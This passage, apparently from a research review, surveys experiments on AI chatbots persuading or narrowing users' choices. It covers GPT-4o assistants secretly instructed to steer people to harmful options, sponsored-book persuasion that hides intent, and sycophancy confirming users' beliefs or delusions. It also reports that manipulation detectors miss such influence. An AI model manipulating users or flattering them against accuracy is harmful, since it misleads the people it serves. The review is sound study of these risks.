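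Users were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot criticised the rival books most. Caveats about the rivals were the strongest predictor, followed by flat descriptions of them. This is a correlation, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation, and a reader who was already uninterested in the other books may have prompted the caveats. The analysis also cannot show that criticising rivals works better than praising the sponsored book, because almost no conversations lacked extravagant praise for the sponsored book.

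Afterwards, participants could keep their book or swap it for one dollar. Salvi and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in this choice, and take this as a sign that persuasion had produced real conviction. But only 30% to 39% of people in each group kept the book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so many participants may have been close to indifferent between several books that suited them. People with firm preferences should be harder to steer, so the 61.2% figure is good evidence about small choices like this one but may overstate how well a chatbot could steer purchases that people care about.

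Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied more serious, though hypothetical, decisions in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants each worked through three situations. Some were purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, and others were emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

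All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative one had a hidden points system that awarded 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

The researchers treated a person's highest-rated option as their likely choice. They counted a shift as harmful if the person left the good option or swapped one bad option for another. Harmful shifts occurred in 28.3% of purchase cases with the neutral assistant and 61.4% with the manipulative one. In emotional cases, the figures were 12.8% and 42.3%. Adding the tactics list made no significant difference (59.6% of purchase cases and 41.5% of emotional cases). With the neutral assistant, 31.7% of purchase cases ended in a shift towards the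 good option, compared with 5.3% with the manipulative one.

The average ratings show more clearly where these gaps came from:

| Change in average rating | Neutral assistant | Manipulative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases: good option | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Purchases: the assistant's target | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Emotional problems: good option | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Emotional problems: the assistant's target | −0.3 | +1.4 |

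The manipulative assistant mostly improved people's opinion of the option it promoted. In the emotional cases, it barely lowered their opinion of the good option. The two groups differed on that option almost entirely because the neutral assistant had improved people's opinion of it. Every group had an assistant, so the experiment compares bad advice with good advice, and the effect includes both harm from the bad advice and the absence of help from the good advice.

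This experiment did not remove any options either. Participants rated the same four before and after, so forgetting an option cannot explain the shifts. However, the assistant with the tactics list often drew attention away from drawbacks. It did this in 23.1% of its replies in the purchase cases, for example by suggesting that the user stop focusing on the price. People can overlook a reason to reject an option even when they remember every option. But this assistant was no more effective than the one without the list, so the experiment gives no evidence that drawing attention away from drawbacks helped.

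### Hidden aims and changes of belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured beliefs, whereas the two experiments above measured choices or likely choices. Its 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. The investing statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants then discussed their question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again.

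Some of the assistants had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The aim was harmful for some participants and beneficial for others. A control group got an assistant with no hidden aim. The researchers also varied whether the assistant knew the participant's background.

Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but this figure does not measure how far manipulation moved people, because it ignores direction and includes the control group. If one person's rating rises by 16 points and another's falls by 16, the average movement is 16 points and the net change is zero. The median change was close to zero, and the standardised effect was small, at about 0.15 standard deviations.

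The assistant's aim did make a difference. Shen and her co-authors say that people whose assistant had a harmful aim were twice as likely to move towards the harmful belief, but their figure of 2.01 is an odds ratio. If 30 in 100 people would otherwise have moved that way, an odds ratio of 2.01 would raise that to about 46 in 100, a substantial increase but well below the 60 that doubling would give.

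Nobody asked participants which alternatives they had in mind, so the ratings cannot show whether someone who came to view risky investments more favorably had heard a good argument for them or had stopped considering paying off her credit card instead.

### Warnings and detection

The book experiments give only weak evidence that labels protect people. With the warning and the "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% of people chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% without them, which is not a statistically reliable difference. Labels may still help, since the standard errors of the two figures imply a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. The comparison is somewhat less secure because the two groups took part in separate experiments a few weeks apart. Even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half of the people would still have chosen a sponsored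 book.

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Those who did usually named the right books (80.1% were sponsored). When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but people still chose a sponsored book twice as often as expected by chance, and only 14.6% reported any bias.

After the researchers had fully explained the experiment, participants could reconsider whether to keep their book. The share keeping it fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one with labels. Salvi and his co-authors suggest that the labels showed people which books had a sponsor, but not that the chatbot's arguments served that sponsor. For instance, the caveats about the other books also served the sponsor, but the labels did not flag those caveats.

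People in the study by Sabour and colleagues also tended to trust the assistants. In the purchase cases, 86.8% of the 38 people with the manipulative assistant described it as helpful. Five of them mentioned signs of a hidden motive in their comments, compared with 11 of the 38 people whose assistant used the tactics list. The researchers had not asked about motives directly, so others may have had suspicions they did not mention.

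Software that looks for manipulative language may not catch the manipulation that people miss. Shen and colleagues ran four existing detection methods on all 1,035 of their conversations and compared the scores with how far each person's belief moved. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated weakly with the size of the change (0.137), and no other score had a statistically reliable correlation. This was a hard test, because it counted people who moved away from the assistant's position as just as affected as those who moved toward it. The result is still a reason for caution about measuring manipulation as Akbulut and her co-authors do, by counting cues in a chatbot's replies.

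### Letting the assistant choose

A person can also let an AI make the whole choice. In their other study, Matz and her co-authors used data from 1,000 Facebook users to compare what people like with what an AI agent would pick for them. For each user, they gave GPT-4o 50 pairs of pages that the user already followed and asked it to choose one from each pair. The model therefore could not pick anything outside that person's tastes. For comparison, they also picked one page from each pair at random.

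The model favoured popular pages, and its choices covered a narrower spread of topics than random choices did. When it had a description of each user, its choices became less generic, but the spread of topics shrank further. These effects were all small, between about 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. On a second measure of variety, based on the personalities of each page's followers, the model without user descriptions scored slightly higher than random choice.

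An agent's guesses about a person's taste can each be sensible but together reduce variety. Suppose 70% of the books a man enjoys are crime novels and 30% are poetry. If someone offers him random pairs from these books, 49% of the pairs contain two crime novels, 9% contain two poetry books and 42% contain one of each. Choosing at random within each pair gives him poetry 30% of the time. An agent that always picks the kind he is more likely to enjoy gives him poetry only when both books are poetry, which is 9% of the time.

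The catalogue study shows that this loss takes different forms. Without information about the user, ChatGPT picked titles that were far more popular than those people picked for themselves, which would make different people's choices more alike. A personalised version picked titles that were more unusual than people's own choices but less varied than the general version's. It therefore kept people distinct from one another while giving each of them a narrower range.

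Matz and colleagues studied variety, both across people and within one person's choices. Their results are not evidence of manipulation, because the agents had no hidden aim and did not try to change anyone's mind. A person who delegates her film choices may watch a narrower range of films while still remembering that others exist. Years of such choices might affect what comes to mind, but neither study followed people long enough to find out.

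### No direct test of removing options step by step

None of these experiments removed options one at a time while keeping the evidence the same, which is the main gap in the case that AI could gradually narrow the options people consider. The persuasive chatbots gave people new arguments along with a slanted view of the alternatives, so we can't tell what effect the slant would have had alone. The lists of drills and jackets left options out, but no one measured how they affected shoppers.

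Such an experiment could use the shop owner's problem. Every participant would first read the same sheet of facts about the five explanations and rate how likely each one is. One chatbot would then keep discussing all five. Another would make the same points about the price rise but stop mentioning household budgets after the first exchange, the missing stock after the second and the road works after the third. Neither would offer new evidence. At the end, participants would list the explanations they still had in mind and rate again how likely the price rise explanation is.

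If people dropped each unmentioned explanation and rescaled the rest to total 100%, the probability they gave to the price rise would go from 30% to 33%, then 40%, then 55%. The first increase is small enough to go unnoticed. After the second, the owner would break even by cutting her prices, and after the third, the cut looks clearly worthwhile.

A third chatbot should drop all three explanations at once. Renormalising gives 55% whether the explanations are removed suddenly or gradually, so a difference between the two versions would need another explanation. If gradual removal moved people further, perhaps they failed to notice a change made in small steps. If both versions had the same effect, that effect would depend on the length of the final list rather than the pace of removal.

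The fault-tree studies are the closest existing evidence and give some reason to expect an effect. But the students given a pruned diagram had never seen the missing branches, whereas the owner started with five explanations of her own, so she might well ask why the road works explanation was dropped.

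## Chatbots that agree, and the alternatives users stop testing

The shop owner can also start the narrowing herself. Suppose she tells the chatbot that her price rise drove customers away, and asks whether other shops have seen the same. The chatbot describes a bakery, a florist and a bookshop that all lost trade after raising their prices. These cases fit her explanation, so she feels surer of it. But the chatbot chose them because she had asked about prices. If she had blamed the road works, it could just as easily have described three shops that lost trade to road works.

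She mistakenly counts the three cases as independent evidence. They would have been independent if three shopkeepers who didn't know about her theory had each told her what went wrong. All three cases may be true, and perhaps nobody meant to mislead her.

This is one form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### How fitting examples raise confidence

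Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what such examples would do to a perfectly rational user. Such a user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after she has seen some data d:

p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d)

Here p(h) is her belief beforehand, p(d|h) is how likely the data would be if h were true, and p(d) is how likely she thought the data were, averaged across all her hypotheses. The rule works well when the data come from the world. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws the data from p(d|h*), where h* is the hypothesis she has stated, so she sees what she would see if h* were true.

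Suppose 100 shop owners with the same problem have only two explanations left, the price rise and the road works, and consider them equally likely. Fifty tell the chatbot they suspect the price rise, and the other fifty say they suspect the road works. Each asks it for a typical customer complaint. If the price rise is to blame, 80% of complaints will be about prices and 20% about parking. If the road works are to blame, 80% will be about parking and 20% about prices. The chatbot writes each complaint to match the owner's stated suspicion.

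Of the 50 owners who suspect prices, 40 get a complaint about prices and go from 50% to 80% sure that prices are to blame. The other 10 get a complaint about parking and drop to 20%, so the group's average is now 68%. The other group is likewise 68% sure of the road works on average, which leaves 32% for prices. The average for prices across all 100 owners is still 50%. After ten complaints each, both groups would be about 97% sure, on average, of the explanation they started with, and the overall average would still be 50%.

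If the road works were the true cause, one real complaint would lower both groups' average belief in the price explanation to 32%, and further complaints would take it towards zero.

The average stays put with any number of hypotheses, as long as people state each one about as often as they believe it. The data they receive between them then follow p(d), and averaging their new beliefs gives back the old ones:

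Σ p(d) p(h|d) = Σ p(d|h) p(h) = p(h), summing over all possible data d

The true cause does not appear in this equation, so the group makes no progress towards it. If everyone instead stated the most likely explanation, the average would drift towards that explanation, whether or not it was right.

The user in this model calculates correctly from a false assumption about where the data came from. An owner who knew that the chatbot wrote complaints to suit her would give them no weight. Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues published another formal analysis in February 2026. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* summarises their conclusion as a warning that agreement can drive even a perfectly rational person to delusion. Both analyses describe idealised users, so experiments are needed to show whether real people behave the same way.

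### A game with three numbers

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in 1960 in which he told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a secret rule, and they proposed other triples to find out what it was. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many people suspected something narrower, such as "numbers rising by two", and proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12. Wason told them that these fitted, and they grew confident in their guess.

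In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule was "even numbers", and an AI agent supplied example triples over three rounds. Each of the 557 participants got one of five agents. One chose triples that fitted the participant's current guess, another supplied random even numbers, and a third was GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour.

| Source of the examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
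|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Triples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a further version, the agent chose triples to challenge the guess, and confidence fell by 20.6 points.

Someone who guesses "rising by two" and sees 14, 16, 18 has good reason to feel surer if the triple was drawn at random. If the rule were just "even numbers", three random even numbers between 2 and 100 would form such a run only about once in 2,600 draws. But if the agent chose the triple to match the guess, the run is no reason to feel surer. A random triple such as 38, 4, 90 would refute the guess immediately.

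Wason's participants could have learned something from their own tests, because any triple they proposed might have broken the rule. When an agent supplies only triples that fit both the guess and the true rule, none of them can refute the guess. People then stop considering the broader rule "even numbers", or never consider it, even though they have seen no evidence against it.

The default chatbot did not differ significantly from the confirming agent in either discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths go further and call the two statistically equivalent, but they treated any difference in discovery of up to 11.9 percentage points as negligible, which is generous when the default group's rate was only 5.9%. Their 90% confidence interval for the confirming agent's rate runs from 3.4 points below the default chatbot's to 8.2 points above it. The evidence for a gap between the default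 chatbot and random examples is much stronger.

Three rounds of an abstract number game are very different from a conversation about a failing shop. Participants had nothing at stake and no long-standing opinions about the rule. Batista and Griffiths note that people's beliefs about politics or their own lives might be harder to shift, or that chatbots might confirm them even more readily. The chatbot may also have interpreted a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, which would often be helpful. Because every group got its examples from an AI agent, the experiment cannot show whether the default chatbot left people worse off than working alone.

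### Political opinions and personal quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four LLMs. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with chatbots that challenged them made their attitudes less extreme and less certain.

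The researchers attributed these two effects to the one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversations to validation. The selection of facts, which also produced the effect in the number game, may therefore matter more for belief than flattery does. People viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they would have had little reason to discount what the sycophantic ones told them.

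These results come from a preprint, and they mostly concern chatbots made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable. As Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The sycophantic and disagreeable versions did shift them, but only some of the time.

Personal quarrels are harder to check against facts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer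 in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

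| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still present, where people knew the whole story. Neither a warm tone nor the AI label reliably changed the effects. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval. The ratings measure beliefs and intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later made up with anyone.

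The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's account of a quarrel. This resembles an omitted branch on a fault tree, except that the missing item is someone's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this omission narrows the user's focus to self-affirmation. The mechanism is plausible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of the replies. To test it, researchers would have to keep the approval the same and vary only whether the reply describes the other side.

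The experiments also had no neutral group, because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They compared approving replies with disapproving ones instead, so some of each gap may come from the disapproving replies, which made people less sure of themselves, and the data cannot show how much.

### Agreeable advice can still add objections

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and conversations lasted about three minutes.

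The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and about 62% of the considerations it raised were on the user's side. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than in the group without a chatbot. They would have been further apart if the chatbot had entrenched people. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82.3% thought the chatbot would push people apart.

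A chatbot's list of considerations can favour a person's view and still be more balanced than the person's own list. Suppose the shop owner is leaning towards cutting her prices and has thought of two reasons to do it and none against. If the chatbot lists five reasons for the cut and three against, it favours her view but also gives her three objections she had not considered. The results fit this account, since the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

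Sycophancy still had an effect, doubling the bias towards supporting considerations to 59 points and removing most of the moderating influence. People who used the more sycophantic chatbot ended up about as far apart as those with no chatbot. This effect is in the same direction as the one Rathje and colleagues found, but the starting point is different, because ordinary advice was pulling people towards the middle.

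The number game may have turned out worse because its examples were more one-sided. Advice with three objections out of eight gives the user more to think about than triples that all fit her guess. The economic study also described each decision fully and defined the range of answers, so participants did not have to come up with the options themselves, whereas the shop owner has to think of possible explanations for her sales. The study is therefore good evidence that agreeable advice need not entrench a choice, but weaker evidence about explanations that users never think of.

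The studies also seem to disagree about whether people want sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues people rated approving replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But their ordinary chatbot already agreed with people most of the time, while the other two teams offered one that contradicted them. People may well like agreement only up to a level that existing chatbots have already reached. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) complicates this a little, since most of its participants chose sycophantic AI even over more balanced versions, because the conversation was easy and they felt understood,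 not for the quality of its advice.

### Users change the chatbot's position

A user who wants to avoid all this might ask the chatbot to argue against her, but that works only if it keeps arguing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues tested how long a chatbot keeps opposing a user. They instructed GPT-4o to take the opposite side to each participant on one of 50 controversial topics, in a debate lasting at least ten minutes. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could look up the topic online.

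The researchers measured each side's position before and after the debate on a five-point scale. GPT-4o moved by 1.19 points on average, and by 1.48 when it had information about the participant's background and opinions. The people moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points, only slightly more than the 0.75 in the control group, and neither difference was statistically reliable. In the ordinary debates, the average gap between person and chatbot halved, from 3.46 to 1.71 points, mostly because the chatbot moved toward the person's position.

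The comparison somewhat exaggerates how one-sided the movement was. The chatbot started close to the far end of the scale, so it had little room to move except towards the person. The human figures count movement in either direction, so they include people who became more convinced of their original view. The study does show that a chatbot instructed to disagree still shifted its position within ten minutes.

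This matters for the alternatives a user considers, because the opposing case is one of them. Suppose the shop owner asks a chatbot to argue that prices are not the problem. She defends her theory, and after five exchanges the chatbot concedes that she has a point. She may conclude that her theory survived a serious challenge, even though the chatbot would also have conceded if she had defended the road works theory. Jiang and colleagues did not find that such concessions made people more extreme, so this risk remains unconfirmed.

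### Real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topic and end the conversation after a few minutes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had outside experiments on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers used Clio, an analysis tool that protects users' privacy, and rated each conversation for three kinds of risk.

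Reality distortion is the risk that the user will come to hold false beliefs. The shop owner would face this risk if a chatbot confirmed her suspicion that the council had closed the car park to ruin her. Value judgement distortion is the risk she would take by letting the chatbot make moral judgements for her, such as whether her rival is a bad person. Action distortion is the risk she would take by letting it make decisions that depend on her values, such as by sending her landlord an angry letter that it wrote and she hardly read.

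Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. Risks of all kinds were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical ones. In the worst cases, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to a grand spiritual identity, with words like "CONFIRMED".

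The ratings measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely records what the user believed or did afterwards. But some users described acting on conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, and others regretted sending messages it had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These cases show that the harm can happen, but not how often it does.

Users often asked for the responses that put them at risk. In some conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more, they repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send word for word, with requests such as "give me the script". Others addressed Claude as a master or guru and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Deference is not always harmful, as Sharma and colleagues emphasise, and someone may knowingly choose to rely on advice. But these users themselves helped to produce the slant in the chatbot's answers, much as the shop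 owner does when she asks only for cases about prices.

Among the conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk also got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such approval can affect how future chatbots behave, because developers commonly train a preference model to predict which replies people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If people like agreement, the chatbot learns to agree, even though nobody intended it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it also sometimes favoured the riskier ones.

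The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have begun to trust chatbots with more personal matters. The data come from different conversations at different dates, so they cannot show that individual users became more dependent.

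The preprint *Playing with the dials of belief* proposes that adjustable features of a chatbot's behaviour could make users hold their beliefs more or less firmly. It starts from clinicians' descriptions of patients whose delusions seem closely tied to long conversations with LLMs, and from reports of milder shifts in conviction among many more users. These reports cannot establish whether the conversations or the changes in belief came first, since someone developing a delusion may also spend more time talking to a chatbot about it.

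Conlon and Schwardmann have already varied chatbot agreement on a small scale. More sycophancy changed people's choices, but in three-minute conversations about economic decisions, it did not make those choices more extreme than the ones people made without a chatbot. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to vary agreement over weeks of conversation about beliefs that people care about, and stop if someone began to lose touch with reality.

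## Small steps: gradual requests, shifting frames and commitment

In her first conversation with the chatbot, the shop owner moved in small steps from asking why her sales had fallen to asking which prices to cut. She may have wanted to stay consistent with the steps she had already accepted, she may not have noticed how much the question had changed, or she may have come to regard the price explanation as her own idea.

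Warnings about gradual persuasion often fail to distinguish these three processes, though each calls for a different remedy. If she is going along in order to stay consistent, she could have a friend take over the conversation halfway, since the friend should not feel the same pressure. If she missed the change, showing her the first and last questions side by side may be enough. Neither remedy would help much if she already thinks of the explanation as her own, because she would then defend it.

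### Agreeing to a small request

In the classic experiment on commitment, published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every product. Of the women who received only this call, 22.2% agreed. Other women had answered a few questions about household soap three days earlier, and 52.8% of them agreed. Psychologists call making a small request before a larger one the foot-in-the-door technique.

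Each group had 36 women, so the percentages represent 8 and 19 women. In another group, the women agreed to answer the soap questions but did not go on to answer them, and 33.3% agreed to the visit. Agreeing to the favour seems to have had less effect than doing it.

In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden. About 17% agreed when asked only this, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny road-safety sign two weeks earlier. Nearly half of those who had instead signed a petition to keep California beautiful also agreed, even though a different person had made that first request and it was for a different cause, so loyalty to the first caller cannot explain the result. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

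Later research found a much smaller effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, found a correlation of .17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. The soap experiment's figures give a correlation of about .32. If 22% of people agreed to the large request alone, as in that experiment, a correlation of .17 would mean that about 38% agreed after a small request, instead of the 53% in the experiment.

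The effect also required a prosocial topic, such as a charity or road safety, and varied with whether people got an incentive for the first favour. Freedman and Fraser's explanation would account for the role of the incentive, since someone who was paid to answer questions about soap can attribute her helpfulness to the money. Cutting prices or buying software is hardly a prosocial cause, so the shop owner's case is outside the conditions under which the technique has worked reliably.

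Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, identified six processes that the technique may trigger: self-perception, reactance, conformity, consistency, attributions and commitment. Not all of them favour the requester, since a second request can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed. This helps explain why the procedure works in some studies and fails in others.

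In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or a new one make the large request, either immediately after the small one or two days later. The small request raised agreement in every combination except when the same person asked again immediately. In that case, people were less likely to agree than if they had never received the small request. A chatbot that makes both requests in a single conversation resembles this case. People may not resent a chatbot's demands as they resent a stranger's, but that would need testing.

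The technique also works better on some people than on others. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter supporting aid for the homeless and, a few days later, to help with a food drive. The first request made students with a clear and stable picture of themselves more likely to agree to the second, but not the others. This is surprising if small favours work by changing how people see themselves, because those least sure of who they are might be expected to change most. Perhaps people need a settled self-image before they draw conclusions about themselves from a single signature.

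Starting small may not be essential for gaining compliance. The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses, then follows it with a modest one. Dillard and colleagues found a correlation of .15 for this technique, about the same as for starting small. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the classic 1975 door-in-the-face experiment and found the effect again. This replication is reassuring about old compliance research in general, but it is not direct evidence about starting small.

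All these foot-in-the-door experiments measured whether people agreed to a request they were free to refuse. A woman who let the men into her kitchen may have come to see herself differently, but she need not have changed her mind about soap or anything else. She also wasn't obeying an order against her own judgement. The studies therefore don't show that a person who accepts a small claim becomes more willing to believe a larger one.

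### Changes too small to notice

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman studied gradual change in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Participants played auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars. The auditors earned a share of each estimate they approved, but risked a fine if caught approving an inflated one. Over 16 rounds, the estimates climbed to the same suspicious level, gradually for some auditors and in a jump for others. Auditors were about twice as likely to approve the final estimates after a gradual rise.

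Gino and Bazerman interpret their results as showing that people fail to notice a standard eroding when each step is small. The experiment does not separate this explanation from commitment, because an auditor who has seen the estimates rise gradually has usually also approved many slightly inflated ones. Rejecting the next estimate would mean admitting that the last one was doubtful too, so commitment could produce the same result even in someone who noticed every step. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks rose by 15 volts at a time, also mix the two processes. A cleaner test would bring in a new auditor for the last few rounds, who had watched the estimates rise but approved none of them.

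Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she was responsible for falsified data in four papers. She denies this. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, but an independent replication would be more useful than usual.

Small steps could also work on someone who notices each one. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed in *Social Judgment* (1961) that a person has a "latitude of acceptance", a range of positions around her own that she finds acceptable. She has no firm view about positions just outside that range, and those further away fall in her "latitude of rejection". She tends to see a claim in the latitude of acceptance as closer to her own view than it is, and may move towards it. She sees a claim in the latitude of rejection as more extreme than it is, and dismisses it.

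Suppose the shop owner gives the price rise a 30% chance of being the main cause, accepts claims up to 20 points from her own view, and moves halfway towards any claim she accepts. A chatbot that opens by saying the price rise is 90% likely to be the main cause doesn't change her view, because that claim is 60 points away. If it says 50% instead, she moves to 40%. If it then says 60%, she moves to 50%, which is already well past the point where cutting her prices looks worthwhile. Continuing in this way, it needs six messages in total to bring her to 90%. None of them contains new evidence, and she could accept each one without objecting.

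This scheme assumes that her range moves with her view and never narrows. She might instead remember where she started, or grow suspicious of an adviser whose estimate rises with every message. The width of the range also depends on who is speaking, so a highly trusted persuader has little need to go gradually. In 1966, Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko gave students an essay claiming that people need less sleep than they think, with the recommended amount ranging from eight hours down to none. When the essay was attributed to a YMCA director, a recommendation of three hours changed opinions most. When it was attributed to a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, one hour did.

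### One frame and a series of frames

A conversation can also persuade someone by changing how it describes the problem. "Why have my sales fallen?" and "How do I win back the customers my prices drove away?" are about the same shop, but the second question assumes that prices caused the fall. Even a careful answer to it won't consider other causes, such as a problem with the car park.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration of framing in 1981. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die,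 while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Every student saw both options, so the framing changed their choices without narrowing the set of options. The study measured the effect of a single frame by comparing people who saw one description with people who saw the other, so it cannot show what happens when the description shifts a little with every message.

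In 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported experiments in which people saw opposing frames on a political issue, days or weeks apart. Most people gave too much weight to the latest frame because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message kept the view they formed then. A chatbot that drifts in one direction differs because its frames don't compete and are only minutes apart. Still, the results suggest that the effects of successive frames don't necessarily accumulate, since later frames may replace earlier ones.

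An experimenter could test this by leading one group from "Why have my sales fallen?" to "Which prices should I cut?" through five intermediate questions, and asking another group the last question straight away. As with an agenda, the steps would matter only if the two groups ended with different beliefs about why sales had fallen.

### Explaining a view one never held

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to study how people come to treat a choice as their own. In their 2005 experiment, participants chose the face they found more attractive from pairs of photographs. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, he secretly handed them the other one. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, sometimes mentioning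 features that only the face they were handed had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, on political opinions, which might seem harder to swap than preferences between strangers' faces. Participants rated their agreement with statements on current political issues, and the researchers covertly altered some of the answers to indicate the opposite position. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while another also had to give arguments for them.

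Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among participants who had argued for those answers. People who did well on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

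This result is directly about belief, and the effect lasted longer than most in this field. It also complicates the ordinary advice to ask a person for her reasons. Doing so usually makes her think harder, but here the reasons tied her to a view she had never expressed. She looked for support for only that position because she did not know it was in question.

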